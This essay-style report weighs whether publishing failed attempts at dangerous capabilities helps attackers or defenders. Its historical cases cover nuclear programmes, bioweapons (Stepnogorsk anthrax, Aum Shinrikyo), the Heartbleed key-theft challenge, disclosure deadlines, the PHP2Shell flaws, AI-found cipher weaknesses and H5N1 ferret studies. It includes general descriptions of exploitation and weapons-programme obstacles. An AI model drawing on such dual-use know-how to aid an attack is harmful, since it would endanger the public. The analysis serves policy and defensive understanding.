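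The Iraqi physicist Imad Khadduri told the Associated Press that in 1987 he found a box of Manhattan Project books and reports in a locked room at the library of Iraq's atomic energy commission (Hanley, 2003). The United States had donated them in 1956 under Atoms for Peace, its programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. Khadduri's group then collected 164 patents relating to calutrons. He said that within four months the engineers had a large amount of information they could apply immediately.

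Another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, was less consistent about how much the documents helped. In *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, Albright and O'Neill (1999) compared a report Hamza had drafted with interviews their institute had conducted. In the draft, Hamza wrote that the Manhattan Project reports were generally useful but not detailed enough to remove some of the bottlenecks. In the interviews, he said the reports had provided the solution to a persistent electrical problem. Albright and O'Neill found the draft deficient and the interviews inconsistent in places, and Hamza did not respond to their queries, so neither version is strong evidence.

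Hamza recalled finding wrong equations in an American technical book and not knowing whether the errors were deliberate. The Iraqi team worked out the equations for themselves, became suspicious of other Manhattan Project documents, and ran experiments to check published figures, many of which turned out to be correct. Iraqi agents had also brought home a good deal of bogus information. Checking used up some of the time that the documents might have saved, and a reader of published failures would also have trouble knowing what to trust.

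Written information also did little for some of Iraq's other problems. Hamza said that buying equipment was easy but installing and maintaining it was hard. The abstract of *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts spending on the calutrons at up to $8 billion and finds no sign that Iraq would have avoided serious difficulties in scaling up production. But the Los Angeles Times commentary reported that knowledgeable people thought Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of 1991 without the Gulf War. Bombing stopped the work that year, so nobody can say which assessment was right.

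The American documents that helped Iraq described a success. The calutron was the first enrichment process that worked, so Iraq knew from the literature that the method was sound before it spent anything, which it could not have learned from an account of a failed attempt. The case is better evidence about methods that people abandon as inefficient. Calutrons use enormous amounts of electricity, but Iraq had it, and using them was easier than getting modern machines past export controls. According to the Los Angeles Times, Western intelligence agencies were watching for newer technology and did not recognise the calutrons.

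Only part of this case concerns failures. The notes on what had gone wrong for the Americans came with a working design, and they probably saved the Iraqis some trial and error. Two scientists' recollections are not enough to show how much of the $8 billion effort the notes saved.

### Graphite and the German reactor

During the Second World War, a group of American physicists withheld a successful result that would have corrected a mistake made by German physicists. Physicists in both countries were trying to find out whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The reactors they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, seemed to be the only practical choice, but it would work only if it absorbed almost no neutrons.

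In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University measured neutron absorption in graphite and found it extremely small. Their colleague Leo Szilard, who had been urging physicists to keep such results from Nazi Germany, asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews, recounts that Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi agreed.

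Later that year German physicists did their own experiments, and in a report dated January 1941 they wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a substantial number of neutrons. They then abandoned carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. In terms of the search example, they had crossed the working route off their list, and the only people who could have corrected them were not publishing their results.

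The silence also misled Germany's enemies. Weart notes that Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously, and that French scientists had committed to deuterium. When the French group escaped to England, the British followed it in choosing deuterium. The Columbia measurement could have led all of them to pursue carbon.

The effect of the graphite mistake is uncertain. Weart suggests only that publishing the figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials learned that purer graphite might work and settled on deuterium because it looked cheaper. If he is right, the mistaken measurement was only part of the reason they chose deuterium. Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb. Weart lists two further discoveries from 1940, also unpublished, that led to the weapons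 used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

If the case has any weight, it counts against a simple version of the roadmap argument. A failure that rests on an error can hold an attacker back until someone corrects it. If the Germans had published their measurement, the Columbia group would have seen the error and had good reason to say nothing. But honest researchers would have gone on believing the result too, as the British did even without a German paper.

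A published failure can be hard to correct safely. Suppose a laboratory reports that three routes are dead ends, then discovers five years later that one of them works. A correction would tell every reader which route to take, so it would do much more harm than the original paper, but leaving the mistake in print would mislead defenders. Before publishing a failure, a laboratory should consider what it will do if the result turns out to be wrong.

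### What written records leave out

The most general objection to the roadmap argument is that written accounts omit the skills that matter. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, sets out the evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A protocol leaves out its authors' tacit knowledge, some of which they may not know they have. It also reflects the equipment, supplies and even the water of the laboratory where they wrote it.

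Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it work. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of testing. Production took five years, and the product still differed from the original.

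The staff at Stepnogorsk had instructions for something that worked, and the people who wrote them were willing to help. An outsider reading about a failed attempt has neither. The objection is therefore a strong one against the idea that a detailed laboratory record is close to a recipe.

The argument that written reports can't convey practical skill is less convincing for a simple list of dead ends. Growing a difficult organism may take years of practice, but anyone can skip a method that is reported not to work, so negative findings are unusually easy to pass on in writing. A skilled team can use the whole list, but a reader without the relevant skills gains little from it, since they would probably fail even with a method that works.

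A team can also fail because it lacks skill, not realize this, and honestly report that the method doesn't work. In the search example, such mistakes make the published tests miss a working route more often, so an attacker can expect to save less.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations rather than individuals, and disappears when a team breaks up. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to build. In the abstract of her earlier paper, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that covert programmes suffer particularly because hiding restricts the flow of knowledge among their members. Iraq's nuclear programme had the same difficulty. Hamza told Albright and O'Neill's institute that the programme avoided bringing in foreign experts for some of its work because their presence might have exposed it.

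She also rejects the suggestion that AI can supply the missing skills, arguing that a beginner can't tell when its advice is wrong. The mid-2025 laboratory trial only partly supports her, because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held back the beginners in it. The lack of skills is a real barrier, but how large it is in a given year should be measured rather than assumed.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group with ample resources and too little skill. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which is based on interviews and correspondence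 with the cult's former leaders. Bleek worked on an early stage of that research.

Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to make two biological agents and several times released what it had produced. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who had accidentally exposed themselves. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. The work was also interrupted in 1990, when the cult dismantled its facilities because it feared a police raid.

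Bleek blames Aum's failure on bungling at least as much as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, stresses that the cult failed completely despite the time and money it spent, and complains that misinformation led people to draw the wrong lesson. The two judgements are compatible, because Aum's failure shows that money and determination are not enough but can't show how a more careful group would have done.

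Aum Shinrikyo returned to biological agents after its first attempts failed, and also developed chemical weapons, which it used to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. He was willing to believe that biological weapons would not work, and the cult turned towards chemical weapons, which did kill people, as a result.

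Making chemical weapons depends less on tacit knowledge than making biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the Aum study, said at its launch that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", while a person with suitable training can "follow the recipe" for a chemical weapon (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The tacit-knowledge objection should be weaker still for software, because other people can run a published program.

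Danzig and colleagues' study is a published account of failed attempts at a dangerous capability, and a later group could read it as a list of mistakes to avoid. Bleek's analysis suggests that such a list would not have been enough for Aum to succeed. Even if the cult had solved the problem that probably defeated it, it would still have faced several others, from production to dispersal. If an attack has five steps and a group has an even chance of managing each, its overall chance is about 3%, and a publication that makes one step certain raises that only to about 6%. For a group that has already mastered the other four steps, the same publication raises the chance from 50% to certainty.

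## Whether it helps defenders: practice in computer security

When a failed attack is published, outsiders can check the result by trying the attack themselves. If the attack is possible even though the first attempt failed, one of them may get it to work and warn everybody else. Publication also saves other defenders from repeating the work and lets them concentrate on more likely attacks.

Publishing a failed attempt can save other teams from repeating the test and can also let them check the result, but these benefits partly conflict. If every team skips a test because someone else has run it, nobody will discover whether the first result was wrong. Checking also requires skill and resources. Anyone can download open-source software and attack a copy of it, but few laboratories can repeat an experiment on a dangerous virus. A correction is useful only if it arrives while defenders can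 still act on it.

The main objection to publishing failed attempts is that defenders may treat a weak negative result as strong evidence of safety and leave a flaw unrepaired. The same report can mislead an attacker into missing an opportunity, but defenders may lose whatever they were protecting. Computer security is a good field for comparing these effects because software is easy to test and the history of a flaw often comes out later.

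### The Heartbleed challenge

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used for encryption. An attacker could send a malformed message to make a vulnerable server return up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which could include passwords. The vulnerable code had been in use for two years.

Nobody was sure whether the returned data could include a server's private key, the secret number a website uses to prove its identity. Someone who stole the key could impersonate the site even after its owner fixed the bug, so the owner would also have to replace the key and revoke the old certificate, the public document that links the key to the site. This was difficult to do everywhere at once. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) warned that the revocation system was not designed for use on that scale, and that replacing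 all of the company's certificates together could break the systems that issue them.

Cloudflare, which runs servers for other companies' websites, published its post on 11 April, twelve days after repairing its own systems in response to an early warning. Its engineers had used Heartbleed to attack a test server and searched gigabytes of the data it returned without finding any of the private key. They thought they had failed because the server loaded its key into a low part of memory when it started, incoming messages went into higher parts, and Heartbleed could only read upwards from a message.

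Cloudflare warned in the post that failing to steal a key did not show that nobody could. But it also concluded that stealing keys from most servers of this type was at least extremely hard and probably impossible. It then put a deliberately vulnerable server online and invited the public to steal the key.

The first person succeeded in about nine hours. Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* identifies him as Fedor Indutny, a software engineer who sent at least 2.5 million requests that day. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre followed 50 minutes later, after about 100,000 requests. Cloudflare added a correction to the top of its original post and advised everyone to replace their keys. The server received more than 75 million attacks in five days, and the company eventually listed 14 winners. One of them, a doctoral student, needed only the first 50 blocks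 of memory he had collected.

In a later post, Cloudflare explained what its engineers had missed. The original key did stay out of reach, but OpenSSL made temporary copies of parts of it and left them in memory. The more traffic a server handled, the more likely these remnants were to end up where Heartbleed could read them. Cloudflare's test server was on a local machine with little traffic, whereas the challenge server was busy. The engineers had therefore run a very large number of trials under conditions that made success unlikely. The company estimated that a dedicated attacker could get a key within two hours, and expected the attack to work on other kinds of server too.

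Website owners gained the most from the challenge. On the Friday morning, those who read Cloudflare's post had a reasonable excuse to put off replacing their keys, but by the evening they no longer did. Attackers also gained, because they learned that the theft was possible and could soon read how the winners had done it. Anyone who had saved data from vulnerable servers now had a reason to search it again. But a fix for the bug was already available, and owners could make a stolen key much less useful by revoking it.

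If Cloudflare had kept its failure private, someone else would probably have shown before long whether keys could be stolen. People were already speculating about this, and Cloudflare's post mentions reports of a key taken from a different type of server. Owners would have waited longer for the answer, but they would not have been wrongly reassured first. They would have been worst off if Cloudflare had published its failure without holding the challenge, because a well-informed company's opinion that theft was probably impossible might then have gone uncorrected for days or weeks.

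Despite its own reassurance, Cloudflare had begun replacing the keys it managed for customers before the challenge started. Some invented figures show why this was sensible. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Heartbleed could expose keys, and that tests like Cloudflare's would detect such exposure 80% of the time. After the tests fail, the chance is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. Suppose also that attackers will have stolen any key they could, and that a stolen key costs its owner ten times as much as a replacement. Replacing the key is then worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. The failed tests lower that chance, but the owner should still replace the key and would be wrong to treat 17% as zero.

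The Cloudflare case is good evidence for publishing a failure together with an invitation to disprove it and the means to do so. It is weaker evidence for publishing failures in general, because thousands of people could attack Cloudflare's server at once without hurting anyone, and the bug they were using was already public.

### Embargoes, deadlines and patches

Most flaws are still secret when a researcher finds them. Coordinated disclosure therefore begins with an embargo, a period in which neither the researcher nor the software's maker publishes the details. The maker uses this time to write a patch that repairs the flaw and send it to users. Many researchers set a deadline and publish when it expires, even if the patch isn't ready.

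The deadline exists because makers were sometimes slow to fix flaws without one. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, says its researchers let makers choose the timing for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some were never made. By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and only 95 of them (4.5%) had become public without a patch. Project Zero credits the deadline with much of the improvement, though makers may also have become faster for other reasons.

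Publishing the details of a software flaw before a patch exists mainly helps attackers, because users can do little with the information. Once there is a patch, the details help defenders judge how urgently to install it and check that it works. The patch also reveals much of the withheld information, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure. Withholding the details after that point mainly affects defenders, who seldom have time to compare the versions themselves.

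AI has made this analysis much faster. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of that wait in *Policy and Disclosure*. She argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and that the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. Three days later, Anthropic also shortened its deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), arguing that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

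| Policy | When the finder publishes details |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 30 days after a patch, or on day 90 if there is none |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90, patched or not |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60, patched or not |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30, patched or not |
| Anthropic, before 2027 | 45 days after a patch; deadline of 90 days if there is none |
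| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days after a patch; deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others if there is none |

The table leaves out exceptions, such as the much shorter deadlines for flaws that attackers are already using. For now, Project Zero's new rule delays some publications and brings others forward. Details of a flaw patched on day 20 now come out on day 90 instead of day 50, while details of a flaw patched on day 85 come out on day 90 instead of day 115. From 2028, details of both would come out on day 30, before the second flaw was patched.

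Silvanovich reports that makers worried about a sudden cut to the deadline. Some thought they might have to fix flaws found by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, or that makers who couldn't meet a very short deadline would stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws. Silvanovich does not, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. The two organisations also disagree about the value of waiting after a patch. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers learn from patches, Anthropic's remaining 30 days will keep the details mostly from defenders.

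Both policies assume that secrets about software no longer last long. If that is true, hiding a failed attempt is also less useful. Secrecy delays attackers only briefly if another group is likely to repeat the work within weeks using a better model.

Project Zero has tried announcing flaws without describing them. Since July 2025, it has published the maker's name, the affected product and the date of its report within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The announcement is meant to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products, so that they are ready to pass on the patch. Project Zero was still adding entries to its *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026.

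These notices reveal little because everybody already expects complicated software to contain flaws. This argument is weaker for an announcement about a failed attempt at a rare capability, because the attempt itself may be news. AI could also make the notices more useful to attackers by making it easy to search a named product for flaws. But Silvanovich says that her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and an attacker learns less from a notice about one flaw when the product has many.

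### Flaws that nobody could exploit

A researcher may discover that a program handles memory incorrectly but fail to turn the mistake into an attack. The failed attempt is still useful to defenders, because the program's maker can repair the flaw whether or not anyone can exploit it.

Disclosure rules give less protection to flaws that have not been shown to be exploitable. Project Zero's tracker includes only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security. If a maker decides that a reported flaw is not a security problem and will not fix it, Project Zero publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the maker's reply. It then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anybody may discuss. This gives makers a reason to assess reports carefully and lets outsiders prove them wrong. However, an outsider who finds a way to exploit the flaw may keep quiet about it, and there will be no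 patch.

Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unrepaired flaws makes little difference to attackers, because a typical report covers only one of the several parts an attack needs, and anyone who can build the rest can usually find other flaws to use. When it made this argument, building the rest took considerable human work. Silvanovich's account of how AI has sped up exploitation weakens the argument, because an unfinished attack is more useful to someone who can get a model to finish it.

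PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, provides a recent example of a mistaken judgement. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they were not fixed. Earlier in 2026, a team at Calif, working with AI, developed attacks that could have taken over a large share of the web. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade.

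Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem before it became public. The maintainers could have repaired the bugs but believed they were harmless. This false reassurance did not come from publication, and fewer outsiders were in a position to disagree while the bugs were not public.

If the bugs had been published in 2024, a defender could have shown that they were exploitable and prompted a patch, or an attacker might have secretly found out how to exploit them while every PHP website was still vulnerable. Repairing them in private would have been safer than publishing them or leaving them alone. But the maintainers of free software can't repair everything. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, receives more and more bug reports while its number of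 contributors stays about the same. A negative result helps such a group decide what to repair first. The group should also keep a list of the bugs it puts aside and test them again when attackers' tools improve.

After Calif reported its findings, the foundation spent months coordinating the repair. The largest web hosts received patches before the public release on 21 October 2026. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attack attempts to 17 October. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that someone then leaked the flaws a day before the scheduled release. Website operators without early access could not install the patches until four days after the first known attack attempts.

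Many operators still had much to do after a patch was published. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had been installed. A day's delay matters much more when AI can turn a patch into an attack in hours than it did when attackers needed weeks.

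Nobody knows how the early attackers learned of the flaws. Whittaker suggests that they either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Theft would be a reason to tell fewer people during an embargo, while independent discovery would be a reason to make embargoes shorter. Project Zero already declines most requests to share its reports with third parties because sharing them increases the risk of leaks. Whittaker nevertheless credits the circle of trusted companies with preventing many break-ins.

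The mass hacking many people expected had not happened by the end of October, although Arghire reports widespread activity soon after the patches. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster does not settle this, because it could result from either good preparation or an exaggerated threat. The flaws were hard to exploit, which may have stopped most attackers, but the early patches also protected the companies with the most servers.

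### Failed attacks on ciphers

Cryptography depends on published failures more than any other part of computer security. Most of the encryption in daily use has no mathematical proof that an attacker can't break it. People trust a cipher, a method of encrypting data, because many capable researchers have tried to break it and published how far they got. In a joint statement issued on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

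Cryptographers who fail to break a cipher often publish an attack on a weakened version of it. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, encrypts data by repeating a scrambling step, called a round, 10 to 14 times depending on the length of the key. An attack that works on a version with fewer rounds does not break AES, but users can see from it how much safety margin is left. If later attacks work on more rounds, the margin is shrinking and users can plan a replacement.

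Such a paper also shows the next attacker where to resume, as any detailed account of a failure does. Cryptographers accept this risk partly because they need other people to continue the work. If only the designers of a cipher had tried to break it, users would have little reason to trust it. Early attacks also do much less harm than late ones, because the designers can change or withdraw a cipher before anyone relies on it.

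Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first is a new attack on AES with a reduced number of rounds, which does not break the full cipher in use. The second significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that its designers intended to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic published both attacks, and neither affected any system in production.

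Some of these results were easier for outsiders to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only speeds up a calculation that would still take far too long to run can't be tested this way. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A report that a method achieves nothing is even harder to verify, since running the method again shows only that this version of it fails.

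The discoveries came as organisations were replacing older encryption with post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Many of the proposed methods are still under consideration. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because people can drop the proposals it breaks before depending on them and have more reason to trust the rest. He also allowed for a worse outcome, in which AI undermines all the hard problems on which such methods rely.

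On 30 November Anthropic published further results, this time about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several post-quantum methods depend on them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new attack applies to certain lattices with extra structure, and would need a quantum computer with astronomical resources to threaten a system in use. The attack does not improve attacks that use ordinary computers against the main lattice methods, and it does not affect methods based on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser, a professor at MIT who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks people should welcome such findings.

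Published failures can build trust in a cipher only if researchers also publish their successes. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a cipher has a serious weakness, and that researchers would find it within ten years 80% of the time. If they publish every success and ten years pass without one, the chance of a weakness falls to about 2%. If they keep half of their successes secret, it falls only to about 6%. If they keep all of them secret, it stays at 10%, however many failed attacks they publish. Secrecy therefore leaves people who have to choose a cipher with less evidence about whether it is safe. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by announcing that a weakness exists, even if they don't explain it.

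### The December 2026 statement

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not explain the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

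VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Such an attempt lacks only computing power, which can be bought. If the laboratories published the method, a government with a large data centre might be able to finish the work, so they had a much stronger reason for secrecy than with HAWK or the weakened version of AES.

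The remedy is to move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. This takes much longer than installing a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and other organisations may need longer, so a deadline of 30 or 90 days would expire while much of the internet was still exposed. Moving also doesn't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored to read later. But organisations can start moving without knowing what the weakness is, so a warning without details is useful here.

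Secrecy about the method hinders defenders, because outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or look for related ones in other systems. They have to rely on assurance from two companies and a government that the new standards are safe. That assurance is another negative result, reported without a public account of the tests.

The government wanted to restrict the research as well as its publication. According to VandeHei, the government asked the laboratories to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results and build on them. The joint statement argues that testing should continue because companies need to know what a model can do before releasing it, and because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

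Goldwasser wants a clear distinction between disclosing discoveries cautiously and slowing discovery down. She supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, and closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her article have an interest in continuing their research, though these interests don't make the argument wrong.

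Her argument is weaker when the concern is theft. A spy can't steal an attack that nobody has developed, and a laboratory that develops one may give an adversary something the adversary could not have produced itself for years. But if the adversary is only a few months behind, a pause mostly gives up the early warning. The decision depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery, and the companies have withheld the dates that would help outsiders estimate this.

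## Gain-of-function research: failures published, successes delayed

Virologists have also published failed attempts to make a virus more dangerous. Between 2006 and 2012, four groups tested whether altered H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. One group failed, one partly succeeded and two succeeded. A leading journal published the failed attempt after a press briefing. Journals published the two successful studies only after a dispute over whether to censor them.

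H5N1 rarely passed from one person to another, but health officials worried that it could cause a pandemic if it began to spread easily. Between late 2003 and the summer of 2006, it infected 232 people and killed 134 of them.

### The 2006 failure

Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made hybrids of H5N1 and an ordinary human flu virus. The hybrids did not spread from infected ferrets to healthy ones in neighbouring cages, and they caused milder illness than the original H5N1. The human virus did spread under the same conditions, so the test could detect spread.

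The CDC did not keep the work secret. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported the plan in January 2005, a year and a half before the results, and links to that story in *Hybrid avian-human flu virus didn't spread in lab study* (2006). Officials briefed journalists by telephone on 28 July 2006, and the paper appeared three days later.

At the briefing, the CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, warned against reading too much into the finding. The result did not mean H5N1 could never spread between people, she said, only that the change was "probably not a simple process". She told the journalists "I'm not reassured from the public health perspective" and asked them not to use that word. Jackie Katz, one of the lead researchers, said the result applied only to the 1997 strain of H5N1 the team used, and that tests with newer strains would follow.

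These experiments usually involve few animals, which is another reason for caution. If a virus does not spread in any of four pairs of ferrets, the true rate of spread could still be as high as 53%, by the formula for runs of failures.

The CDC press release *Researchers develop new way to assess pandemic potential of influenza viruses* (2006) presented the study mainly as a new research method that other scientists could use to learn what H5N1 still lacked. The headline did not mention the negative result, which appeared further down in the release.

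CIDRAP quoted nobody who thought the CDC should have withheld the result, and the paper never caused a public dispute like the one that followed the later successes. When journalists at the briefing asked whether mixing the two viruses had weakened H5N1, Gerberding replied that the 1957 and 1968 pandemics had both come from mixed viruses.

### A partial success and two delayed papers

In November 2011 the journal *Virology* published a study by another group led by CDC scientists. One of their altered H5N1 viruses spread between ferrets that shared a cage but not through the air, while another spread through the air to some ferrets. The group concluded that H5N1 would need extensive changes before it could spread between people.

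Two other laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already gone further. Each had made a virus with an H5N1 component that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. On 20 December 2011, the government announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

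In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June, both with the details the board had wanted removed.

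The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members had also heard new information about the risks and benefits, some of it in private, and no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. The government had not found a workable way of giving the details only to people who needed them.

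The *Virology* paper was already public when the government announced the board's first recommendation. The recommendation did not cover it, and its publication never became a significant part of the dispute. But it was probably more useful than the 2006 failure to anyone who wanted to continue the work, because it reported progress. A system that reviews only clear successes will miss papers like this one, which report partial success.

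The conclusion of the *Virology* paper also became outdated within months, when the papers from Rotterdam and Wisconsin indicated that the obstacles were smaller than many virologists had supposed. Their results were more consistent with Gerberding's caution. Anyone who had taken the 2006 and 2011 results as evidence that H5N1 was unlikely to spread through the air between mammals would have had to reconsider.

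### What the failure gave its successors

If published failures guide later researchers, the CDC study could well have guided the groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin. They were working on the same question five years later and had good reason to know about the study.

A citation would not show that the study had helped the groups. Scientists cite earlier work to explain why a question is open, to credit a method or to satisfy a referee, and many of the papers they cite did not affect their work. Better evidence would be a grant application or laboratory notebook showing that a group switched plans because of the CDC result. Without such a record, we can only ask what the study contained that the groups could have used.

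The paper reported that particular hybrids of a 1997 strain did not spread. The result could have saved another laboratory from making the same viruses, but it ruled out little else. Leading flu laboratories would probably have heard about it from colleagues anyway.

The CDC's test may have been more useful to later researchers than its finding. A group trying to change a virus needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, and the CDC had shown that its test could distinguish a virus that spread from one that did not. The test was useful whether or not the hybrids spread, so withholding only the negative result would not have kept the test from anyone.

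The study also left open whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread, which could have drawn other scientists to the problem. But H5N1 was already one of the most closely watched viruses in the world. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supported the work in both Rotterdam and Wisconsin.

The paper therefore most likely saved the two groups a little time. It could have saved a less expert group more, but such a group would also have lacked the tacit knowledge to benefit. The case offers little evidence that publishing this failure caused the successes, but it can't rule out that the paper helped a little.

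### Which arguments for redaction apply to a failure

The main argument for publishing the 2012 papers in full was that health officials who knew which changes let H5N1 spread in the laboratory could look for the same changes in samples from birds and people. Critics replied that different changes might let a wild virus spread, and that many countries collect too few samples, too slowly, for this knowledge to give much warning.

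A failure is much less useful for surveillance. It can show that one combination was not enough, but officials would be unwise to ignore a wild virus because it resembled one that had failed to spread between a few ferrets. The CDC still expected its study to help identify dangerous viruses sooner, mostly because of what it hoped the new test would find later.

Supporters of publication also expected benefits for vaccines and drugs. In an FAQ on a later funding pause, the U.S. government (2014) wrote that gain-of-function studies may show which medical countermeasures are likely to work against a virus that evolves in the same way as the one studied. Failed experiments don't provide a virus to test countermeasures against or a reason to fund them, as successful ones can, and they may weaken the case for preparing.

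The main argument for redaction was that the papers could help someone make a weapon. That argument is much weaker for a failed attempt, which produces no working virus to copy. By the time the board asked for redactions, newspapers had already reported that scientists had made H5N1 spread between ferrets, so redaction could protect only the details. The 2006 paper did not show that airborne spread was possible, though it did describe how the CDC made and tested its hybrids.

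Accidents were a separate concern. Redacting a paper doesn't reduce the risk of an accident in the laboratory that already has the virus, but it may reduce the number of other laboratories that make it. Publishing a failure can also discourage other laboratories from trying the same experiment. Suppose five laboratories plan the same experiment, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident. If the first publishes its failure and the other four cancel, the chance of at least one accident falls from about 1% to 0.2%. The benefit disappears if those four try variations instead.

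The CDC worked under tight containment because nobody knew beforehand whether the hybrids would spread. A failed experiment can be just as dangerous while under way as a successful one. This is a strong reason to review proposals by what they might produce, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the results.

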